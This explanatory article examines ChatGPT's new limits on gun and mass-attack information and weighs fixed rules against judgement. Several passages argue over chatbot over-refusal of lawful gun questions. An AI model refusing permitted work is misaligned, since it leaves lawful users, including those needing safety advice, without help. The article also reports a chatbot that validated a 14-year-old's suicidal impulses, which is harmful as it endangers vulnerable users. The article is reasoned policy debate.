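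ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers obtained them, even if the detail is available elsewhere online. OpenAI wrote that this limit applies "regardless of a user’s age or reason for asking". A historian will therefore not get more detail by explaining a research project. People can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims.

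### Fixed rules and judgement

The day before announcing these limits, OpenAI published a revised Model Spec that gives judgement a larger role. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), it organised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach them why the principles matter.

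The two documents take different approaches but do not strictly conflict. The Model Spec lets OpenAI set firm boundaries, and the limits on weapons information for teenagers can be one of them. The instructions cover the cases within that boundary, so the model has little left to judge.

A fixed rule makes sense when a chatbot has almost no way to tell a harmless case from a dangerous one and a mistake could be very serious. It is also harder for a persistent user to argue with. Its weakness is that it gives the young target shooter and the would-be attacker the same answer, even if the conversation contains good evidence of which one is asking.

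A chatbot that uses judgement can consider that evidence, but a user who lies well can influence its decision. Whether judgement or a firm prohibition is better therefore depends partly on how much damage a successful lie could do. Instructions for making a weapon may justify a firm prohibition. Lying to get a comparison of recoil does very little damage, so judgement is better for an adult's question about recoil.

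### The dispute over lawful gun questions

People who want chatbots to refuse more questions about guns can point out that a refusal doesn't take away anyone's right or ability to buy one. The householder can still visit a shop, phone a range or read a manufacturer's website. A shop assistant can let a customer hold several pistols and may notice that someone is drunk or distressed, which a chatbot can't do nearly as well. If refusing more questions delayed even a few dangerous people, that might justify a few minutes' inconvenience for everyone else.

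The argument is strongest for people in crisis. Suicidal impulses often pass, so a delay may save someone who would never search as persistently as someone planning an attack. A chatbot can also do harm without revealing anything new, because it can hold a long, sympathetic conversation with the user, unlike a website that lists pistols. The 21 prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December warned that chatbots tend to mirror their users and can validate harmful impulses, ABC News reports. One of their examples was a 14-year-old Florida boy who shot himself in 2024 after discussing suicide with a Character.AI chatbot.

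OpenAI has accepted that information can be worth restricting even when people can find it elsewhere. According to 24matins, it limits details of past attacks to avoid making the attackers famous or giving others a model to copy. A supporter of strict rules could extend this reasoning to firearms and argue that a chatbot should not make dangerous information quicker to find or easier to use.

Opponents can use the same fact, that other sources exist, to argue the opposite. An attacker can find a recommendation as quickly as the householder can, so a refusal barely slows the few dangerous users. Nearly everyone it inconveniences is innocent, according to the base-rate calculation.

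Lawful users sometimes lose more than a few minutes when a chatbot refuses. A person hiding from a violent partner may not want to be seen in a gun shop. A nervous first-time buyer may take advice from a salesman who earns more by selling a larger pistol, or may buy a gun without asking about training or storage. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the purchase misses a good opportunity to give the safety advice that Everytown itself recommends.

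Refusals also inconvenience lawful businesses. Knighton writes that the Ohio gun shop that complained about ChatGPT had used it for a successful campaign to sell products before they arrived in stock. The shop could still write its own advertisements, so the refusal made its work slower and less convenient, which is a weaker objection than the loss of safety advice.

The strongest objection to stricter monitoring is that it may deter people from asking for help. A gun owner with suicidal thoughts might benefit from a chatbot's advice to call a crisis line or leave the weapon with a friend, but may say nothing if they believe that mentioning a gun will bring the police. Nobody has measured how often this happens, or how many dangerous people chatbots have delayed by refusing to answer questions about guns.

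The case for answering is stronger when an adult who shows no warning signs asks which lawful handgun to buy. The answer adds little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, and the chatbot can also mention training and storage. The case is weaker when someone asks how to build an untraceable gun or avoid a background check, because fewer honest people need the answer and a shop assistant would not give it. It is also weaker when someone asking about guns shows signs of being suicidal or planning violence, whatever the exact question.

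Everytown and Knighton both want AI companies to act when users are in danger, but they disagree about what counts as a sign of violence. A householder might write that they would shoot an intruder to protect their children. That could describe lawful self-defence, but it also combines an interest in firearms with a stated willingness to shoot someone. Under the prosecutors' proposal, that combination might start the irreversible "crisis protocol". The protocol would stop an attacker from passing off a real plan as role play, but it could also stop the householder from explaining that they were talking about a break-in.
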